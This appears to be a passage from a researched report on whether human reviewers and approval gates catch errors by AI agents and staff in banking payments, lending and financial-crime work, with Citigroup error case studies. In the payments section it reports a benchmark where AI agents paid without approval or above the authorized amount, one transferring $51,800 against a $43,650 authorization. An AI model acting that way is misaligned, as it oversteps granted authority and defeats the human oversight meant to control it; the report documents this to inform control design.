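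In the search experiments, the target was in the picture, but many approval screens don't show the evidence of an error. Aldermoor's reviewer, however alert, can find the misplaced decimal point only by looking at the invoice.

Coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that mishandled people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often users catch errors when prompted.

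The reviewer needs diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that would probably look different if the action were wrong. Many natural checks do not provide it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A payments reviewer might compare the amount in the payment request with the amount in the agent's explanation and find £18,500 in both. But the same agent wrote both, so the amounts would probably match even if the payment were wrong.

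How much a review reduces errors depends on what the reviewer checks. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and every correct payment passes. If 95 percent of wrong payments also pass, the error rate among approved payments falls from 0.2 percent to 0.19 percent. If only 5 percent of wrong payments pass, it falls to 0.01 percent. Rereading the agent's explanation is closer to the first check and comparing the payment with the original invoice is closer to the second, but a log would record both as "reviewer checked the amount".

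### From coding to payments

No published experiment appears to have measured how often bank staff catch errors in payments that an AI agent proposes. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* discusses bored reviewers who miss AI mistakes, but it relies on expert opinion.

The closest banking benchmark, *Bank-World* (2026), tests AI agents but does not measure whether a reviewer would notice a bad request. The agents do simulated banking work and must get approval through a review queue before making certain payments. In 41 attempts, agents either acted without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. One agent saw that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although it was authorized to transfer only $43,650. A gate in the harness would have blocked these payments.

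Until someone runs the missing experiment, a bank has to judge which parts of the other evidence apply to its own staff. Payments reviewers also see long runs of similar requests, nearly all of them correct. They read fluent explanations from the same system that may have made the mistake, and the evidence they need to check a payment is often in another document. When they approve a wrong payment, nothing on the screen shows it. These conditions resemble the ones in which developers and volunteers missed errors, so a bank should not assume that its staff would do better.

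The working conditions are less similar. A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to finish something else, and approving it lets her get back to work, whereas a payments reviewer's job is to review. The reviewer may also have to answer to a manager for approvals recorded under her name, while Anthropic's testers risked nothing. Both differences should make her more careful, unless the bank also judges her by the number of cases she clears.

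She may also have more time. Aldermoor's reviewers spend five minutes on a case, compared with eight seconds per decision in Yan's study and a median of 16 seconds with the plainest screen in Hossain's. At five minutes each, 50 cases take more than four hours, so the drop that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts may come at a different point or not at all. Reviewers lose this advantage if the queue is long and they start to skim.

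Payments are also easier to check than most code, since judging a command may require knowing what a script does on a particular machine. This makes wrong amounts and duplicate payments easier to catch, as long as the reviewer can see the records. It helps much less with a false invoice that matches the payment.

Long experience could make reviewers better or worse at catching errors. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and Hossain's about 20, whereas a bank reviewer may do the job for years. She will learn which suppliers send odd invoices, which should help, but she will also see the agent get thousands of payments right, which could make her less likely to catch its mistakes.

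These unknowns affect where the £10,000 threshold should be set. In the first break-even example, where a review costs £6, the threshold becomes about £8,300 if Aldermoor's reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, as Yan's participants did. If they catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about £36,800, and reviewing an ordinary £18,500 payment would cost more than it saves.

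## Does human review improve lending and financial-crime decisions?

In lending and financial-crime work, people review a model's judgement about a person, and it is hard to tell whether they have caught an error. A payments reviewer can check an amount against the invoice, but a loan officer has to predict whether an applicant will repay, and a compliance analyst may never find out whether a customer was laundering money.

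### Good loans that go wrong

Suppose Aldermoor earns £1,500 on a £12,000 loan if the borrower repays, and loses £7,500 after recoveries if she defaults. If p is the chance of default, the loan is worth making when

(1 − p) × £1,500 > p × £7,500

This holds whenever p is below one in six, or about 16.7 percent. An applicant with a 10 percent chance of default is therefore a good customer, worth £600 on average. An officer who refuses her has made a mistake even if she would have defaulted, while a default after approval is bad luck.

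The bank can judge officers fairly only over many decisions, and it has to weigh two kinds of error. With these figures, lending to someone who defaults costs Aldermoor five times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Ms Hale would weigh the errors differently, since a wrongful refusal would deny her the loan.

### The missing answers

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label.

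Suppose an agent recommends approving 1,000 applicants with an average default risk of 10 percent, and an officer refuses 50 of them. The table compares an officer who refuses at random with one who has some skill.

| | Random refusals | Skilled refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 5 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 45 | 30 |
| Effect on profit | −£30,000 | +£105,000 |
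| Default rate among approved loans | 10% | 8.4% |

Aldermoor can observe only the last row. A good year for the economy could also bring the rate down to 8.4 percent, so the bank can't judge the officer's effect unless it knows what the rate would have been without the officer.

If an officer lends to people the agent would have refused, every default appears in the bank's accounts. The bank does not see which refused applicants would have repaid, so officers have a reason to be strict.

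Models trained only on issued loans also lack outcomes for applicants who were rejected. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents assemble evidence on credit risk and a human reviewer makes the decision. Its prediction model was trained on 1.1 million loans issued by LendingClub, an American online lender. Tiwari tested the predictions, the policy search and the routing of requests, but not whether they improve a reviewer's decisions.

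The published results imply that about 26 percent of the 2018 loans that the model flagged as likely defaults did default. Aldermoor's break-even point is a default rate of 16.7 percent, so the bank would be right to refuse the flagged loans as a group. A reviewer might still override the flags because most flagged borrowers repaid, but she improves decisions only if she can tell which flagged applicants are safer than the rest.

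### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

An experiment can avoid part of the selective labels problem by randomly giving some lenders more discretion than others and comparing their whole portfolios. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right decision in each case.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomized experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In late November 2018, about half of the firms, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit if they had information the model didn't have. The others saw no change.

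Firms with the slider deviated from the model's recommendations by 18 percent more than the comparison group did. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and didn't lend more in total.

Their customers then paid more reliably. The share of credit that slipped from on time to late fell by 13 percent more than in the comparison group. An outside credit score for their portfolios (on a scale of 0 to 100) improved by two to three points more. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports lower credit risk and more sales orders.

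The gain came almost entirely from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private companies with accounts, firms with the slider did no better than firms without it. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already reflected public information, so people had an advantage only when little was publicly known about the customer.

Where several suppliers competed for a customer, extra discretion led to worse payment. Sales orders also rose much more at the firms with that discretion, so they may have accepted slower payers to win business rather than out of carelessness.

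The experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine working alone, because some firms could already depart from the recommended limits before it began. It covered only two months of later payments, and the team had not registered its customer subgroups in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The overall result is still strong evidence by the standards of this field because the slider was assigned at random.

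### Loan officers who interview the applicant

A Chinese lender to small businesses relied on an AI model alone for lending decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the firm wanted customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of the firm's officers approved in 2024.

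The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The firm then randomly assigns the case to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

With the officers' changes, the average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. But the officers reduced the value of about 43 percent of the loans, and their worst changes lost more than their best ones earned. On average, the officers added only 0.2 percent of the amount lent.

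The conditions they worked under mattered more than that average. The last column converts the published effects into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Condition | How the study detected it | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the interview | Longer notes, or notes on business prospects, family support, an explained lawsuit or a referral | +0.2 to +0.5 |
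| Conflicting incentives or weak supervision | Officer and borrower from the same home town, sales staff in remote areas, officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Distrust of the model, or fatigue | Requests for data the model already had, complex loans, peak hours, days around holidays | −0.2 to −1.5 |

In July 2024 the firm began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, information from interviews added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but distrust and fatigue did more. This suggests that a bank can't fix officers' fatigue by paying them bonuses.

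The estimate of 12,109 yuan should be treated with caution because no loans were actually made on the model's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the officer's terms or the model's. But the officers lent about 27 percent more than the model recommended. If the larger loans caused some of the defaults, the estimate wrongly counts those defaults against the model's smaller loans too.

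The study also includes no refused applications, because privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping them. According to the firm, officers rarely refuse a loan the model has approved. The results therefore cover officers who change a loan's terms or approve an applicant the model refused, but provide little evidence about officers who stop bad loans.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans assessed by an algorithm had 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than loans assessed by people. The algorithm and people performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people's performance fell sharply as loans became riskier and more complex.

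This need not conflict with the suppliers' success with obscure customers, because a complex case is different from an obscure one. A borrower with five other loans and three sources of income is complex, and software is good at combining many figures. A small private firm with no public accounts is obscure. The bank has little information about it, and a supplier who talks to the owner every week can add some. A bank that sends all its "difficult" loans to people would be treating both kinds of case alike.

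*Second Opinions* suggests that human reviewers can sometimes improve lending decisions without any new information. LendingClub selected some borrowers at random for verification, which led a person to review the algorithm's decision. The reviewers charged these borrowers higher rates than others with identical credit profiles, and the increases predicted defaults that the algorithm's score had missed. The study attributes this to people reading the same information differently, and partly to caution.

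### Disagreement in the right places

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), he says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a few corrections. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other, but frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

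Seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving many more who defaulted. A bank would be unlikely to get the same improvement by setting its officers a target for overrides.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved most when they had both the machine's explanation and extensive information about the applicant. This combination also reduced gender bias. One plausible reason is that an explanation is useful only to someone with enough other facts to check it against.

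### Bankers with a biased adviser

When an AI system discriminates, a human reviewer may discriminate in the same way. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, using a game instead of real loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

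First, 528 members of the public played the borrowers. Each received a small sum, which the game tripled, and chose how much to send back. The researchers trained two versions of an AI model on the results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and the "fair" version left them out. Each banker then chose between two borrowers 12 times, and earned more if the person they picked sent back more. Some bankers received advice from the fair model, some received advice from the generic model, and some received none. The human resources staff did a similar task with job applicants.

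The participants who got the generic advice knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair advice.

- Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans.

- With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained.

- With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

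Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They overrode both good and bad advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment's design supports this conclusion for overseers who were not asked to prevent discrimination. The bankers' pay depended on whether loans were repaid, not on fairness, and they got no feedback on their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Many real loan officers work under similar incentives.

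The experiment also shows why a single catch rate can't cover every purpose. The generic lending model matched the borrowers' behaviour 91.7 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent, although both figures are probably too high because the researchers didn't set aside test data. If gender really helped predict repayment in this sample, a banker who rejected a biased recommendation could make the decision fairer but the prediction less accurate. The bank has to decide whether catching an error means correcting an unfair decision or an inaccurate prediction.

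### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

Experiments outside banking provide a broader test. The best-known summary, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the current generation of AI models, so the summary is partly out of date.

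In one of these experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent, so the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In a second task, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either did separately.

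Vaccaro and colleagues express such differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
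| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The last row matters most for a human oversight gate. When the model was better than the reviewer, adding the reviewer made decisions worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

Neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference on average, so a bank shouldn't assume its explanation screen helps. This doesn't refute Lu's lending results, because the effects varied greatly between experiments.

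Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update by the same research group, found that people with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35 across 171 results), though they did better than people alone (g = +0.53 across 1,955 results). The loss has not clearly grown, because the ranges of uncertainty for the old and new estimates overlap.

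A bank can't apply these averages directly to a gate. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a threshold sends only selected cases to a reviewer. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The comparison with "the better of the two" also requires knowing which is better, which is hard to establish in lending because banks see repayment only on the loans they make (the selective labels problem).

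### Money-laundering and sanctions alerts

In a typical money-laundering check, an analyst reviews alerts from the monitoring software and either closes them or passes them to an investigator, who looks at the customer's history and the other accounts involved. The bank then decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. In sanctions checks, an analyst uses details such as dates of birth to distinguish people on the sanctions lists from those who only share a name with them.

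Most money-laundering alerts are false alarms even when the software is good, because laundering is rare. Suppose 100 of a million payments involve laundering, and the software flags 90 of these along with 0.2 percent of the innocent ones. It raises about 2,090 alerts, of which about 2,000, or 96 percent, are false. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 100 laundering payments.

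This is why banks want agents to sort alerts. An agent can gather the account history, write a summary and recommend closing the case, and an analyst then signs off. Suppose the agent recommends closing 1,900 of the alerts and is wrong about ten. An analyst who approves every closure unread will be right 99.5 percent of the time. If she catches 60 percent of the wrong closures, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, she will still close four real cases. If she catches 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, she will close about nine.

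A bank that wrongly closed a financial-crime alert would probably never find out. Borrowers eventually default on bad loans and customers complain about wrong payments, but a wrongly closed alert usually leads to no such signal. Even when the bank reports a suspicion to the authorities, it seldom hears whether the suspicion was right. Selective labels are therefore a worse problem for these alerts than for lending, where the bank at least learns the outcomes of the loans it approved.

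There is little public data on how often analysts wrongly close real cases, and there are few controlled tests of people who approve an agent's closures. U.S. Bank's sampling below its alert cut-off found a great deal of suspicious activity that nobody had reviewed, but it tested the cut-off, not the analysts. A vendor's claim that its agent halves the number of false alarms doesn't show whether it also closes real cases, because closing half of all alerts at random would halve false alarms too.

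In the meantime, the lending studies suggest checking whether reviewers can get information the agent lacked. An analyst may learn something the agent could not by asking the customer's relationship manager about an unexpected transfer, but an analyst who sees only the agent's summary has less information than the agent had.

### When a reviewer adds value

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested whether new information helps professional radiologists more than a second opinion does. AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

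A second opinion can help less than expected, partly because people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this correlation neglect. People treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, even when both rest on the same facts.

Suppose an applicant like Ms Hale starts with a 5 percent chance of default, or odds of 1 to 19. A missed card payment doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or a 9.5 percent chance. Aldermoor's model has already taken the missed payment into account and reports a raised risk. The officer sees the model's warning, then finds the same missed payment in the bank statements and doubles the odds again. She now puts the chance at 17.4 percent, just above the break-even point, so her careful reading of the file leads her to refuse a profitable customer.

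In the earlier example, the officer who noticed a previous tenant's name on Ms Hale's credit file found a fact that contradicted the score and that the model could not have found by recalculating. Aldermoor could send its officers the applications where they might find such facts: those with a thin credit file, conflicting reasons from the model, or a question that a phone call could settle. It would also have to give officers time to make the call, because in eight seconds they can only agree with the model or guess.

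## What do banks' own payment and trading errors show about second approvals?

Courts and regulators have reconstructed a few large bank payment errors almost minute by minute. Three well-documented ones happened at Citigroup in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and none involved an AI agent. In each case, people entered the wrong values, and colleagues or warning screens failed to stop the error.

### Revlon and the three boxes

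Citibank, Citigroup's main banking arm, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon had to pay them interest up to the day of the exchange and, for convenience, decided to pay all the other lenders their interest too, $7.8 million in total. The loan was not due for another three years.

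In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, according to the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a federal appeals court ruling. This triggered the interest payments. Staff then had to direct the remaining $894 million, the principal, to an internal "wash account" to keep it from leaving the bank.

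By default, Flexcube sent money out of the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each. The bank's manual listed all three, but the employee who set up the transaction ticked only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure added a senior manager's final approval to maker-checker, in which a maker enters a payment and a checker verifies it. All three people believed the PRINCIPAL box was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The checker emailed the manager that the principal was set to go there, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

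At the last step, the checker saw a warning that funds would leave the bank and had to choose whether to continue. The warning did not include the amount. He clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. A correct transaction would presumably have triggered the same warning, so he could not use it to detect the error.

Less than an hour later, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker still saw nothing wrong, because he thought the figure was the transfer to the wash account.

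### Why the extra approvals did not help

The checker found the error himself at about nine the next morning, during a routine reconciliation. This compares the money that should have moved with the money that did, and it showed very large discrepancies. He had no more expertise than the evening before, but this evidence did not depend on what he believed about the boxes.

Even then, the team first suspected a software fault. The manager warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly", and he learned only later that day that his team had left two boxes unticked.

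A simple model shows why a fourth approver with the same training would probably not have helped. Let b be the share of wrong payments that come from a belief all the reviewers share, and suppose nobody catches those. Let m be the share of the other wrong payments that each reviewer misses independently, and n the number of reviewers. Then

share of wrong payments missed = b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

If b is 20 percent and m is 30 percent, one reviewer misses 44 of every 100 wrong payments, two miss about 27 and three miss about 22. At least 20 get through however many reviewers the bank adds. If the bank already has two reviewers, adding a program that catches half of the shared errors and nothing else would reduce the number missed to about 17, fewer than if it added a third reviewer.

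For the Revlon payment, that program could have been very simple. Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest about an hour before the payment, so the program could have compared the roughly $8 million coming in with the $902 million about to go out. That check would have worked even if nobody understood the three boxes.

Agents could make shared mistakes more common. If Aldermoor's agent writes one explanation for each payment, the reviewer and the senior colleague who takes over a difficult case both start from it. The note about the wash account had a similar effect at Citibank, because it gave the manager a conclusion to agree with. A second reviewer would be more independent if she saw the invoice and the payment request before the agent's explanation or her colleague's opinion.

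### Two years to get the money back

Citibank began asking for the money back the afternoon after the payment. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten others, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. They had a strong reason to keep the money because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value.

Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake must normally return it. One exception lets a creditor keep money it was owed if it did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. In 2021 a federal district court applied this exception and let the lenders keep the money. Each had received exactly the principal and interest outstanding on its share of the loan.

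The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and because the loan was not yet due, so they had no right to repayment at the time. In December all ten managers signed an agreement to return the money, and the judge dismissed the case (Bloomberg, 2022). By then about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022).

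The case suggests that a single percentage understates the uncertainty in s, the unrecoverable share in the break-even formula. Citibank stood to lose about 57 percent of the principal after the first judgment, but almost none after the appeal and the agreement. It had still gone without about $500 million for up to 28 months, which at an illustrative interest rate of 3 percent a year would cost $35 million before any legal fees.

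The mistake was also hard to undo because it looked like a proper repayment. If the sum had been random, nobody would have believed that a lender was entitled to it. An agent that pays the right supplier the full amount of a genuine invoice, but two years early, could leave a bank in a similar dispute.

### A $58 million order becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The order was therefore for 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

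The trader checked the basket's size in only one field, which normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader saw the expected number and continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms in the UK, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the other 646 were soft. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all", without scrolling through the list.

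The hard blocks stopped any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box that showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
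| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale during the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data and market closures for the holiday. Its algorithm spread each remaining sell order over the day, but an index of European shares outside the UK still fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

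No second person had to approve the order, so the case is more about warnings and limits than second approvals. Two teams were supposed to watch trading as it happened. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

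Like Citibank's checker, the trader found the mistake on a different screen. At 09:07, the trader was checking a colleague's entry in the risk system and expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The screen instead showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts.

### Warnings and hard limits

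A warning leaves the decision with the person who made the mistake, who has usually already decided that the order is right. The pop-up appeared at 08:56, and orders began to reach the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with the 711 warnings and the final confirmation in 40 seconds at most. Reading the warnings at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

The most useful warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total value. The basket had exceeded the limit, but the system could not calculate the total without the data feed, so the warning showed only that the total could not be found. Blocking any basket whose value the system could not calculate would have been safer.

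Traders were also used to dismissing these pop-ups. The PRA reports that in a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader closed one from the same system and said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that managers did not monitor how often staff overrode soft limits. A bank that lets reviewers override warnings about an agent's payments should at least count the overrides, because staff who dismiss a warning almost every time learn to ignore it.

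The FCA argues that well-designed pop-ups help traders pause and review an order. A single line with the total would have been better than 711 separate warnings, but the last box did show a total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK".

Hard blocks did much more, stopping over half of the basket by value without needing anyone's attention. But the $2 billion limit was much too loose. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the limit was some 12,000 times the size of a typical order. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, which was still small enough to pass.

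Citigroup also had no hard limit on a basket's total value in London. Its New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error, and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The two UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total, though the PRA's share also covered weaknesses going back to 2018.

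For Aldermoor's agent, the equivalent is a cumulative limit across all customers, which would stop a batch of wrong payments that are each below £10,000.

Hard limits can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the PRA, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in another system between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. In 2021 a software bug switched off the control on duplicate orders. Citigroup then generated more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second, and an exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring detected them. Whoever proposes or approves payments should therefore not be able to change the limits, and the bank should regularly send test payments to confirm that the limits still work.

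A hard limit also misses smaller errors, because it has to be higher than the largest legitimate transaction. If the trader had only added a zero and tried to sell $580 million, the $4 billion limit would not have blocked the order. Aldermoor could similarly cap its agent's payments at £1 million and still pay £18,500 on an invoice for £1,850. The cap would stop a very large error that a reviewer missed, but catching smaller errors still requires comparing the payment with the invoice.

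Some blocked transactions will be genuine, so someone must be able to release them. Aldermoor could require that person to come from outside the payments team, read the invoice and type in the amount she expects. Copying a number from the invoice is harder to do without thinking than clicking "OK".

### $280 becomes $81 trillion

In mid-March 2024 a sanctions filter stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a Citigroup customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff cleared them quickly, but the payments stayed stuck in the system. The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report.

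The amount field on that screen came prefilled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee did not delete them, and in April the bank credited the customer's account with $81 trillion. The report does not explain how the zeros produced exactly that figure.

A second official who checked the entry also missed the mistake, and the entry went through at the start of the next business day. About 90 minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours after that, and no money left the bank.

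Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes Citigroup's response that a payment this large "could not actually have been executed". The entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and Citigroup says other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank. This is plausible, since the sum was about 540 times the bank's market value. If so, the bank had a working limit on outgoing payments but no limit, or a very loose one, on entries in its own books.

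Almost any amount limit on the backup screen would have stopped the entry. Even a $1 billion limit would have worked, although it is over three million times the $280 payment, because the mistaken entry was 81,000 times that limit. A limit would not have caught a mistaken entry of $2,800, though. Staff were re-entering existing payments, so the software could have required the new total to match the original $280, which would have caught an error of any size.

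In the same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business almost moved about $6 billion by pasting a customer's account number into the field for the dollar amount. *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025) reports that staff found the error on the next business day. Citigroup has since introduced a company-wide tool to vet unusually large payments, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*. A check that rejects an amount identical to the account number would have been enough to stop this error.

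### The three errors compared

| | Revlon, 2020 | Share basket, 2022 | $81 trillion credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $58 million | $280 |
| What the approver saw | An email that the principal was staying inside, and a warning without an amount | The trader saw −58,000,000, 18 of 711 warnings and a $196 billion total | An entry from a screen that starts with 15 zeros; no fuller account is public |
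| Was the check independent? | No: three people shared one false belief | No: the trader checked alone | A second person checked, but how is not public |
| What stopped the error | Nothing before payment; reconciliation found it the next morning | Hard blocks and suspensions stopped most of it; the trader cancelled the rest | A third employee noticed the account balances |
| Could the bank recover the money? | About $385 million soon; the rest took a lawsuit | It lost $48 million | Yes, by reversing the entry |

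In every case, the person who found the error was looking at its effect on balances or positions, not at the instruction that caused it. Banks can also show reviewers the expected effects before a payment is made, because a reviewer who has misunderstood a field may still notice a result that makes no sense. Aldermoor's approval screen, for example, could show that the furniture maker's balance will fall from £30,000 to £11,500 and that the bill is ten times last month's spending on timber.

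Catching an error afterwards helps only if the bank can still recover the money. The 90-minute delay in 2024 did little harm because the credit stayed inside Citigroup. In 2022, about 14 minutes of selling cost $48 million. If an agent sends an instant euro payment, even a prompt balance check will probably come too late.

### Near misses and missing successes

These cases are a poor guide to how often second approvals fail. When a checker refuses a wrong payment, the maker corrects it and nobody outside the bank hears about it. Errors become public when money is lost, someone sues, a regulator issues a fine or an employee talks to a journalist. These three errors became public because they got past the people who should have stopped them.

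The details of the Revlon case are public because ten managers refused to return the money. If they had all repaid it in August 2020, the error might have stayed internal, as the $81 trillion credit did for ten months.

The only published count is from Citigroup, which had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report described by The Irish Times. A near miss here means the bank processed the wrong amount but eventually got the money back. Several former regulators and bank risk managers said near misses this large were unusual in the American industry, but banks do not have to report them, so nobody can properly compare Citigroup with its rivals.

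The fall from 13 to ten does not show that Citigroup's controls improved, because numbers this small can easily differ by three through chance.

The counts also aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, which requires the number of errors that reviewers stopped. Suppose all 23 near misses got past a second approver and no other errors did. The catch rate would be 50 percent if approvers stopped another 23 errors of that size over the two years and 99 percent if they stopped 2,277, and the published figures are consistent with either.

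Citigroup also attracts more attention than most banks. American regulators ordered it to fix its risk management and data in 2020 and fined it $400 million, then fined it another $136 million in 2024 because the work was late. It was still trying to have the resulting restrictions lifted when The Business Times' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades* reported a further error. Because all three cases come from one closely watched bank, they may reflect where investigators looked as much as where errors happen.

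The famous cases include almost no small errors, because a journalist will write about an $81 trillion error but not about a furniture maker who overpaid a timber merchant by £16,650. These cases therefore make hard limits look more effective than they would be for an ordinary payments agent, whose typical mistakes are too small to trigger one.

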